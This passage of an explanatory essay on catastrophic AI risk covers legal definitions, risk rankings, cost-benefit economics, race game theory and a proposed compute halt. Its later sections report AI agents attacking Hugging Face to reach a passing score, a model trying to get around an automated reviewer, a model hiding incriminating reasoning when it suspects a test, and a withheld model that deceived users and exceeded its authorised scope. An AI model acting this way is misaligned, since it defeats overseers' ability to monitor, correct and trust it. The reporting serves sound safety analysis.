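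The law also requires the model to have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyber attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. California therefore names loss of control, unlike the Lancet Commission. The attack on Hugging Face matches two of the three descriptions, but the law applies only if there is also a risk of deaths or damage on the required scale.

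The words "single incident" can exclude catastrophes that develop gradually. Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe would count only if one of its smaller harms met the threshold by itself, and gradual disempowerment might never produce an incident.

The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", which it defines without a threshold number of deaths. Such a risk comes from the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models are widely used or because they could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the model. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold measures the scale of training rather than the danger, but a regulator can check it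 before any harm occurs.

Unlike California's, this definition can cover slow harms to society. It also covers much less severe harms, since a model could significantly affect fundamental rights without killing anyone. The Act's code of practice names four risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

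### Why the lists differ

Much of the disagreement between these assessments comes from the jobs they were meant to do. The table compares the six on three points.

| Assessment | Time span | Main role of AI | How an unprecedented event gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 30 years | Hazard and risk factor | Congress names it |
| Global Challenges Foundation | Not fixed | Risk factor for war | Editors choose the topic |
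| Lancet Commission | 2025 to 2100 | Tool for malicious users | Experts supply the odds |
| Doomsday Clock | The present situation | Mostly risk factor | The board judges it serious |
| World Economic Forum | Two and ten years | Any harmful effect | The organisers put it in the survey |
| UK register | Two or five years | Chronic problem | Officials write a plausible scenario |

Assessments that agree on the facts can still rate AI differently because they cover different time spans. The AI specialists' 3% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022, comes to about 0.04% a year, or 0.19% over the five years that the UK register uses for accidents. That falls within the register's lowest likelihood band, which covers anything below 0.2%. An official could therefore accept the specialists' figure and still put it at the bottom of the scale. The risk is unlikely to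 be spread evenly, though, and if most of it falls in the next ten years, the official should be much more worried. The World Economic Forum's survey shows the same effect, since its respondents ranked AI 25 places higher when asked to look further ahead.

The way an assessment classifies threats matters as much. Suppose a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus that kills a hundred million people. RAND's assessment would put this under severe pandemics, which include those from synthetic biology, and treat AI as the amplifier. The Lancet Commission would put it under malicious AI, because its entry for pandemics covers only natural ones. If the Commission had sorted its threats by hazard, as RAND mostly did, the entry might have read "engineered pandemics" and AI might have disappeared from the top of the pyramid, even though nobody's view of the danger had changed.

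The Commission also had to decide whether to include events that have never happened. It left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are so improbable in this century, and mirror life because nobody has made it yet and it is too early to estimate the risk. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, published before the launch, calls malicious AI a "wildcard" that the Commission had to take into account. Its decision to include AI is understandable, since AI exists and people already misuse it, but the estimates of extinction risk from AI are no firmer than any that biologists could have supplied for mirror life. The main difference is that a 2022 tournament had already produced estimates for AI.

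Some critics would leave such numbers out altogether. The 凤凰网 column quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, who objects that a 10% or 20% chance of AI destroying humanity can be neither verified nor falsified and is therefore unscientific. She is right that no observation will show whether the true figure was 3% or 10%. But an assessment that omits the risk for this reason in practice treats it as zero, which is no easier to verify. RAND's solution seems better to me because it keeps AI on the list and states next to it how poor the evidence is.

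## How important is the risk compared with more certain problems?

Even if AI could cause a global catastrophe, governments still have to decide how much to spend on preventing it, because the same money could go towards fighting malaria and heart disease, which are killing people now. There are two arguments for giving AI risk priority anyway. One is based only on the interests of people alive today, and the other also includes people who might live in the future. Someone can accept the first argument and reject the second.

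### Counting only people alive today

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death when they decide which roads to improve and which pollutants to limit. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so economists would put the value of a statistical life at $10 million. They estimate such values from surveys and from the extra pay that people demand for dangerous jobs. US agencies use values of roughly $10 million.

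Now suppose that a programme cut the risk of death for each of 340 million Americans by 0.1 percentage points:

340 million × 0.001 = 340,000 expected lives

340,000 × $10 million = $3.4 trillion

The figure of 340,000 lives saved is an average. If the danger would kill everybody, the programme has a 999 in 1,000 chance of making no difference and a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving all 340 million people.

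Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion of up to 9 billion people. A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of such a catastrophe therefore lowers each American's risk of death by only about 0.055 points. They also choose cautious values from the official ranges, pricing a life at $7 million and discounting the benefit by 7% a year for ten years:

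330 million × 0.00055 × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The package would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, so it passes the test. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more realistic, its benefits are over 20 times its cost.

Shulman and Thornley's weakest number is their estimate that the package would reduce the risk of a catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They consider this plausible but have no measurement to support it. Very little of the package concerns AI. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, and nearly all the rest is for pandemic measures.

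The case for the pandemic measures is also stronger. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad happens about once a century. Lowering the annual chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth spending up to $32 billion a year, even if nothing worse than Covid-19 ever happened. Nobody can make the same calculation for AI, because there is no record of comparable AI disasters to base it on.

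However, the AI measures cost so little that even a small reduction in risk would justify them. Under the same cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe over the decade by about 0.0016 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000.

The earlier comparison was with American road safety, which is an expensive way to save lives. Malaria nets are a harder test. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that they save a life for roughly $5,000, so $10 billion at that price would save 2 million people. To save as many on average, AI safety spending would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion by 0.04 percentage points, about 25 times the earlier figure. It might do so, but passing an American cost-benefit test doesn't show that it would save more lives than the best alternatives for the same money.

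### What economists' models recommend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers only AI and uses covid-19 as a benchmark. The United States gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so Jones asks whether similar spending would make sense.

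Jones's main case assumes a one-time 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. The table shows how the result changes when he varies one assumption at a time.

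| Assumption | Recommended spending (share of GDP each year) |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the avoidable part | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

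Jones also ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. This happens when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. With the other assumptions kept as in his main case, recommended spending is zero if the risk is below roughly 0.3% per decade.

Spread evenly over the century, the tournament experts' forecast of a 3% chance of extinction from AI comes to about 0.4% per decade, and the superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 0.05%. Only the experts' figure is high enough to justify any spending in Jones's model.

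But Jones's figure of zero depends on how expensive he assumes safety to be. A few billion dollars is a tiny share of annual American GDP, which is about $29 trillion, and the first few billion spent on research into a new problem may achieve far more per dollar than his model allows. By Shulman and Thornley's method, $10 billion would pay for itself if it removed about 3% of the risk, even using the superforecasters' low estimate. Nobody has measured whether it would, so people who agree about the size of the risk can still disagree widely about how much to spend on reducing it.

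Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting in return for wealth. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will kill everyone.) They imagine a benevolent planner who can either keep human control, with the economy growing by 1.75% a year, or let AI take over, with growth of 30% a year but some chance that AI immediately kills everyone. In their main case, the planner accepts a risk of no more than 0.28%.

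That answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth stops adding to people's satisfaction. In the main case, satisfaction approaches a ceiling, so no amount of growth can compensate for much risk of death. If satisfaction instead rises with the logarithm of consumption, which has no ceiling, the acceptable risk increases to 45%. Most empirical estimates support a ceiling, according to Growiec and Prettner, but economists made those estimates by studying ordinary choices about saving and risk, not choices about extinction.

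Even without a ceiling, the planner would permanently give up 87.5% of all consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. That is the most the planner would pay if the spending were certain to remove the risk. Jones's figures are a better guide to an actual budget because he allows for spending that only partly works.

Both models also assume that a misaligned AI would kill people. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that economists have assumed this without examining what incentives such a system would have to harm or help humans. If some misaligned systems would leave people alive, these models overstate the number of deaths, though people might still lose control of their future.

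### Counting future generations

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. With today's population, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion people, and the second about 80 million more. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people would probably say the opposite. Survivors of the first war could rebuild civilisation, and probably would, as Thorstad notes in *High Risk, Low Reward*, whereas after the second nobody would ever live again.

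The numbers become enormous if future lives count as much as present ones. A billion people living on Earth at any time for the next billion years, for a century each, would come to 10¹⁶ lives. In a passage that Thorstad quotes in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Bostrom works out the value of lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives

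Ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives little weight to harm in the distant future because it discounts future lives. At 3% a year, one life today counts for as much as 2.6 million lives in 500 years. Some researchers therefore drop discounting for questions of survival. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) does so in its main case, includes effects up to a million years ahead, and finds large benefits from halving all human-made catastrophic risk over the next century. Others count only harm before a fixed date. The Lancet Commission ranked AI below obesity on harm that policy could avoid by 2100, but its own panel of philosophers considered that horizon too short, according to GLOBAÏA, an organisation that produces visual explanations of global problems.

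Shulman and Thornley think a democracy cannot base its policy on the argument from future generations, because voters would reject the sacrifices it justifies. If extinction is an overwhelming loss, governments should accept almost any hardship now to make it slightly less likely. For instance, they could cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents never come out. Shulman and Thornley expect that a policy based on the interests of living people would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on future generations.

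### Is the sum right?

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that calculations like Bostrom's greatly exaggerate the value of reducing existential risk. One mistake is to treat risk over the whole future as though people today could change it directly. Humanity's chance of surviving a billion years can't rise by one in 100 million unless it ends up at least that high. This seemingly small increase therefore requires an average extinction risk below about 1 in 540,000 per century, far lower than the 1 in 10,000 that Ord gives for supervolcanoes alone.

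The other two mistakes concern what happens after people avert a disaster. Saving humanity from AI is worth less if something else destroys humanity soon afterwards. The calculations may also greatly overestimate the future population, since birth rates have fallen in most of the world.

In the academic version of *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad adds a surprising point. People usually think that a high risk makes prevention more valuable. Suppose, though, that the risk of extinction is the same, r, in every century. The average number of further centuries that humanity survives is:

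(1 − r) ÷ r

If the risk of extinction is r in every century, humanity survives for an average of 9 more centuries when r is 10%, and 99 when r is 1%. If people remove all the risk from the present century and change nothing afterwards, the averages become 10 and 100. The gain is one century in both cases. That is still worthwhile, since a century contains billions of lives, but it is far fewer than 10¹⁶ lives.

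Removing the risk gains far more if the danger is temporary, an idea known as the time of perils. If the risk is 10% this century and 0.01% in every later one, removing it now gains about 1,000 centuries. *High risk, low reward* finds little support for such a sharp fall, but even a 1% chance of it makes the average gain about 11 centuries. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that assigning a very low or very high probability to humans surviving a billion years would be overconfident.

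The disagreement is about how safe the future will be, not about the arithmetic. There is even less evidence about the distant future than about the risk from AI this century.

Some people distrust any argument that multiplies a small probability by a huge number. A project with a one in a trillion chance of saving 10¹⁶ lives saves 10,000 on average, yet many people would rather rescue 9,000 for certain. Most published estimates of AI risk are far higher than one in a trillion, but the chance that a particular grant or researcher prevents the catastrophe may be very small. That alone is no reason to do nothing, since people sensibly wear seat belts even though any one belt is unlikely to save a life. However, seat belts have a known success rate, unlike work to prevent an AI catastrophe.

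Unstable estimates are a more serious problem, and they affect the argument about living people too. If the risk from AI is 10%, as Ord estimates, eliminating it would save 34 million American lives on average. If it is 0.0005%, as Fodor estimates, eliminating it would save 1,700, worth $17 billion. A government that can't tell which estimate is closer to the truth has good reason to pay for research that would narrow the range, but a weak basis for spending 15% of GDP.

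### Who counts, and who decides?

Many people also reject the idea that we owe anything to people who may never exist. They would say that if humanity died out, no future person would be there to miss out on life. This view removes most of the difference between Parfit's two wars. The usual reply is that possible people seem to matter in other cases, since it would be wrong to create someone who was certain to live in agony. Ord also appeals to the past in *The Precipice*, arguing that a generation that let humanity die out would destroy everything earlier generations had built and handed on.

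The objection is weaker against existential catastrophes that leave people alive. In a permanent dictatorship, or a world run by AI systems, future people would exist and have to live with the result.

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp ask who gets to define the risk. They argue that the field grew out of unusual beliefs, including transhumanism, the hope that technology will radically improve human beings. A definition such as "loss of humanity's potential" depends on what someone thinks that potential is, and a small group of researchers has largely decided this for everyone.

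Some evidence supports the description. *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, by Jehn, Engler and colleagues (Kemp is a co-author), found that most of the research comes from the United States and the United Kingdom, that a small group wrote many of the articles, and that several early researchers had direct connections to transhumanism. This doesn't make the researchers' conclusions wrong. People with very different values would agree that a disaster that killed five billion people was terrible, so the complaint matters most for judgements about the distant future and about which losses count as permanent.

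Shulman and Thornley's approach avoids part of the problem because it starts from what ordinary citizens will pay to stay alive, but it doesn't settle who makes decisions about AI itself. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads to decide whether to take the risk, and think such people may be unusually willing to endanger everyone's survival.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

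Effective altruists often compare problems by their scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is how much good it would do to solve a given share of the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem extra resources would solve, and neglectedness is how few resources it has now. One version multiplies them to estimate the good that an extra dollar does:

(good per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per dollar)

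The last term is neglectedness. An extra $10 million enlarges a $50 million field by 20%, but a $25 billion field by only 0.04%. So even if obesity does more harm than AI, the next dollar may do more good if spent on AI.

By the usual figures, AI safety is very neglected. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, that about 400 people worked on AI alignment in 2022, and that 1 to 3% of AI publications concern safety. By contrast, investment in generative AI alone reached $25.2 billion in 2023, according to an industry index cited in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025).

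These numbers are old. Spending on AI safety and investment in AI have both grown since, and the investment is now very large. The safety total also depends on what counts as safety work, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both easier to control and easier to sell.

Figures for the other risks are patchy too. The Biden administration's 2023 budget requested $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for pandemics, far more than anyone was spending on AI safety, though this was a request rather than actual spending. In 2023 the American government announced $20 million of grants for AI safety research. Private funding for work on nuclear risk has shrunk since the MacArthur Foundation left the field.

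AI looks much less neglected within research on global catastrophic risk. Jehn and colleagues searched a large database of academic work for documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk. The number per year rose from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, and AI was the largest topic, with climate change close behind. The search missed work that uses neither term, including most climate science and much technical research on AI, so it doesn't show that AI risk is studied more than climate change overall.

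Low funding also doesn't prove that a problem is a good opportunity. A problem may receive little money because most people overlooked it, or because those who looked could find nothing useful to do. Assessing tractability is meant to distinguish these cases, but for AI it is the hardest of the three criteria to judge.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

AI already causes harm through biased decisions, false information, invasions of privacy and lost jobs. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics worry that dramatic forecasts take attention away from these harms, and that companies benefit when politicians regulate imaginary future systems instead of the products on sale. The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential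 Risk, asks in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why people shouldn't care about both present harms and future risks.

Price's question has an obvious answer, which is that money and parliamentary time are limited. Whether one concern really crowds out the other is a matter of fact. Swoboda and colleagues break the charge into separate claims, one of which is that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment. They find no evidence for this. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the worry. (One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.)

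Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the best direct test, three survey experiments reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people online between February and June 2024, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, also how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

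The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 increase could easily be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of things they had tested. In every group in the third experiment, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

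One result in the second experiment did suggest distraction. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the same correction, this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. It was probably due to chance, because when Hoes and Gilardi tested for the effect again with 4,800 new participants, they found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, which was also not statistically significant.

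These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. However, they measured opinions after a single reading, not the effect of years of news coverage. People can also rate every problem as more worrying at once, but spending more of a fixed budget on one problem leaves less for the others.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the findings are evidence against individuals being distracted from present harms, but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make well-documented harms less visible. To test that, researchers would have to examine what governments and foundations did after the extinction warnings of 2023, including which laws governments passed and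 whether funding for work on present harms rose or fell.

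## Why is the risk from AI hard to prevent?

Government spending alone would not remove the risk, because developers can't yet choose an AI system's goals directly or confirm afterwards what those goals are. The companies and governments that build AI also compete with each other, so any that slow down may fall behind. And people are bad at judging the risk of disasters that have never happened.

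### What training does

Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, whatever goal lies behind it. Suppose a model gets a high score whenever its code passes a set of checks. It could end up aiming to write correct code or to pass the checks. Both aims lead to the same behaviour, and so the same scores, until the model finds a way to pass with bad code. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a passing score in much the same way.

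Developers can't put the right goal in by hand either. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can give a modern model a particular goal by adjusting its hundreds of billions or even trillions of parameters. Researchers can sometimes find a pattern inside a model that is associated with a certain concept, and strengthen it to change the model's behavior. But they can't say with certainty why a model made a given choice, or what it would do in circumstances unlike its training.

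This also makes repairs hard to check. A programmer can look for the faulty line when ordinary software fails, but a developer whose model lies to users usually trains it further and sees whether the lying stops. If it does, the model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to avoid only the lies the developer can detect.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, think developers are not on track to solve this before somebody builds superintelligence. Part of their evidence is that easier problems remain unsolved. Models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts, and users can still get them to answer requests they are supposed to refuse. These failures are good evidence that present methods are unreliable, but weaker evidence that the methods can't improve in time, because some kinds of misbehaviour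 became much rarer in tests during 2026.

### What a clean test result is worth

Evaluators often use one AI model to test another. The testing model plays the user, invents tools and files for the other model to use, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try a different approach. A small team can run thousands of scenarios this way.

Even so, rare failures are hard to rule out. If a model misbehaved in 1% of tasks, it would still have about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests without a fault:

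0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

If a company's AI agents carried out a million tasks a day and failed at 1% of them, they would fail 10,000 times a day. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, the company would need about three million tests without a failure, all of them similar to real use.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with some encouraging results. The company had drawn on the Hugging Face incident to build a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was allowed to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards used in the company's products, and that Astra never did. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* adds that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of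 misalignment as Sol. Astra also never tried to get around an automated reviewer, which Sol tried to do 5% of the time.

These figures are reassuring only if Astra behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. According to Transformer, a publication about AI policy, Astra is remarkably aware of being tested and can alter its written reasoning to hide incriminating information. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, therefore did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence of alignment. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests, to acknowledge that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

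Test results are less informative when a model can tell it is being tested. As a rough illustration, suppose a model misbehaves whenever it fails to recognise a test. If it recognises half of all tests, its chance of passing ten in a row is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If it recognises 99%, its chance is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Ten clean results are therefore strong evidence against the first kind of model but almost none against the second.

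A model with good intentions can also recognise a test, just as an honest student can recognise an exam. Evaluators can make tests more like real work, and they can check whether a model behaves worse when it shows no sign of suspecting a test. Both are harder if the model can hide its suspicions.

### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it had cancelled the release. According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in how it told users about the work it had done. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the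 Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that it also went beyond what users had asked for without checking back with them.

Better tests won't remove the problem Jain describes. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle is of little use, so developers reward persistence. But some obstacles are deliberate, such as a password the agent doesn't have or a limit on what it may change. Jain called this a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness". A company that rewards persistence too much may get an agent that treats rules as obstacles to overcome.

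The tests worked in this case, and OpenAI cancelled a planned release because of them. However, alignment had worsened between versions within about a month, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about its successor. Cancelling a release also protects only the public, while the scenarios for a sudden loss of control begin inside the company, where the model already exists. To address this earlier stage, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, lists alignment tests and close monitoring for models in internal use.

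Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it. Next time the faults might be harder to see, or the commercial pressure greater, and nobody outside the company could overrule it.

### Failures with no second attempt

Engineers made aircraft safe partly by studying crashes. Developers can also learn from small AI failures, as in OpenAI's new test. But Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. While a system is too weak to take control, people can't directly observe what it would do if it were strong enough.

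The usual reply is that AI improves in steps, so each generation provides evidence about the next. How much that helps depends on the size of the steps. If the first system able to escape human control is only slightly more capable than the last one that couldn't, most of the lessons from earlier systems should still apply. If AI research speeds up sharply, the gap could be large and there would be less time to learn.

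Developers also have to succeed repeatedly. Suppose ten developers each train five generations of very capable systems, and each system has a 98% chance of being safe. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 50 are safe is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If a single failure would be fatal, a method that works is not enough unless every developer uses it, including those in the greatest hurry.

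### The race as a game

AI offers large profits and possibly military power. In 2024 an advisory commission to the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, and President Trump has since declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (both quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). But if the winner loses control of its system, the loser suffers too.

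Suppose that two developers, A and B, can each be cautious or race. If they do the same thing, each gets benefits worth 50 on average. If only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. If either races, there is also a risk of a catastrophe in which each would lose 1,000. A 2% risk is an expected loss of 20 for each developer, and a 6% risk is an expected loss of 60. Each cell shows A's result first.

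| What they do | No risk | Expected loss of 20 | Expected loss of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| A races, B is cautious | 90, 10 | 70, −10 | 30, −50 |
| A is cautious, B races | 10, 90 | −10, 70 | −50, 30 |
| Both race | 50, 50 | 30, 30 | −10, −10 |

With an expected loss of 20, A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 70 instead of 50 if B is cautious, and 30 instead of −10 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 30 each, when both could have had 50 by being cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

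A developer gains 40 by being the only one to race, so once the expected loss exceeds 40, a developer that trusts its rival to be cautious will be cautious too. With an expected loss of 60, for example, racing alone brings only 30. According to Tan (2026), Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a similar result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In their model, restraint becomes stable when the loss from misalignment is greater than the advantage of moving first.

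Tan thinks this holds only before a race has begun. If B is already racing, A gets 50 minus the expected loss by racing and 10 minus the same loss by holding back:

(50 − L) − (10 − L) = 40

The loss L cancels out, so A races no matter how bad the catastrophe would be. In Tan's fuller model, a worse catastrophe even widens the range of conditions in which developers deploy a system they expect to do more harm than good.

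This conclusion assumes that A adds no danger by joining the race. If each racer might lose control of its own system, two racers create more risk than one. In the example, A would hold back even if B raced, as long as joining raised A's expected loss by more than 40. Tan also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing, which is plausible if the first superintelligence brings lasting dominance but much less plausible if rivals can catch up within months.

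Most real developers aren't sure whether a rival is racing. With an expected loss of 60, A should race if it thinks the chance that B is racing is more than one in three. With an expected loss of 200, that threshold rises to four in five. So convincing both sides that the danger is real can help, as long as neither is already sure of the other's intentions.

Talk of an AI race is itself risky. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States, fearing such a race, could provoke one. They add that a race could lead to war, partly because each side would struggle to judge the other's strength.

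### Does a warning slow anyone down?

Tan predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, because the prize for winning remains. OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is some evidence against this. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after the Hugging Face attack. However, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing power. A rival that skipped the monitoring could use that computing power to build better models.

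GPT-6 Astra still came out about two weeks after Heath's report, so the pause was not a general halt. OpenAI may also have had motives other than safety for going slower. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September the company was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. Siddiqui also reports that Sam Altman had discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, though the companies might struggle to agree.

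OpenAI has since proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people could monitor the model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open both the exact limit and how to pass that first check. Competitors are most likely to disagree on those details.

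Changing the payoffs is another option. Tan recommends two methods:

- **Sharing the prize.** If a lone racer got 60 and its rival 40, instead of 90 and 10, racing against a cautious rival would no longer pay in the example with an expected loss of 20. A developer that expected its rival to race would still race, though with less to gain.
- **Making the racer liable.** A penalty of more than 40 for racing would make caution the better choice whatever the other side did. In Tan's model, the liability has to cover the damage to both players.

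Nobody can collect damages after human extinction. Tan replies that the threat of damages still discourages developers from risking it, because they can't know in advance whether a misaligned system will cause a survivable disaster or a fatal one. This could work for companies under one government, but not between the United States and China, because no court could make either of them pay.

### An agreement and how to check it

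Scher and colleagues propose an international halt led by those two countries, to last until people can build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. It would limit the number of calculations used to train a model:

| Training calculations | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | No restriction |

The upper limit is 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Several existing models exceed this limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones on that scale.

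Governments could enforce such a limit by monitoring chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a concentrated supply chain. Under the agreement, governments would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and inspect data centres. Outside monitored sites, nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips in one place. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 10¹⁵ calculations a second, they would take about two years to reach the upper limit.

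The limit would become less effective as training methods improved. If better methods halved the computing needed each year, a model trained at the upper limit in three years would match one that takes 8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train today. The proposal therefore also bans some research into better methods. That ban would be much harder to check, because a research idea uses no electricity and may be known to only a few people. Scher and colleagues suggest interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers, among other measures. Inspections could also expose commercial or military secrets, which gives governments a reason to refuse them.

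A halt by one country would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the rule elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. They accept that their plan would give up useful technology, impose costs on industry and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

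Governments would have to weigh those costs against a risk of unknown size. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% could reasonably prefer to build the system for tracking chips now, because it would be harder to build after chips had spread further, and decide later whether to use it for a halt.

### When the weights are public

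Controls on chips apply mainly to making a model. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, remove its safeguards or train it further. The developer can't monitor what people do with it or recall the copies.

By late 2026, the best open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones. If a company withholds a model because it could help someone make a weapon, the public may gain access to the same ability within a year, unless other developers also withhold such models. The delay is still useful if defenders use it to prepare.

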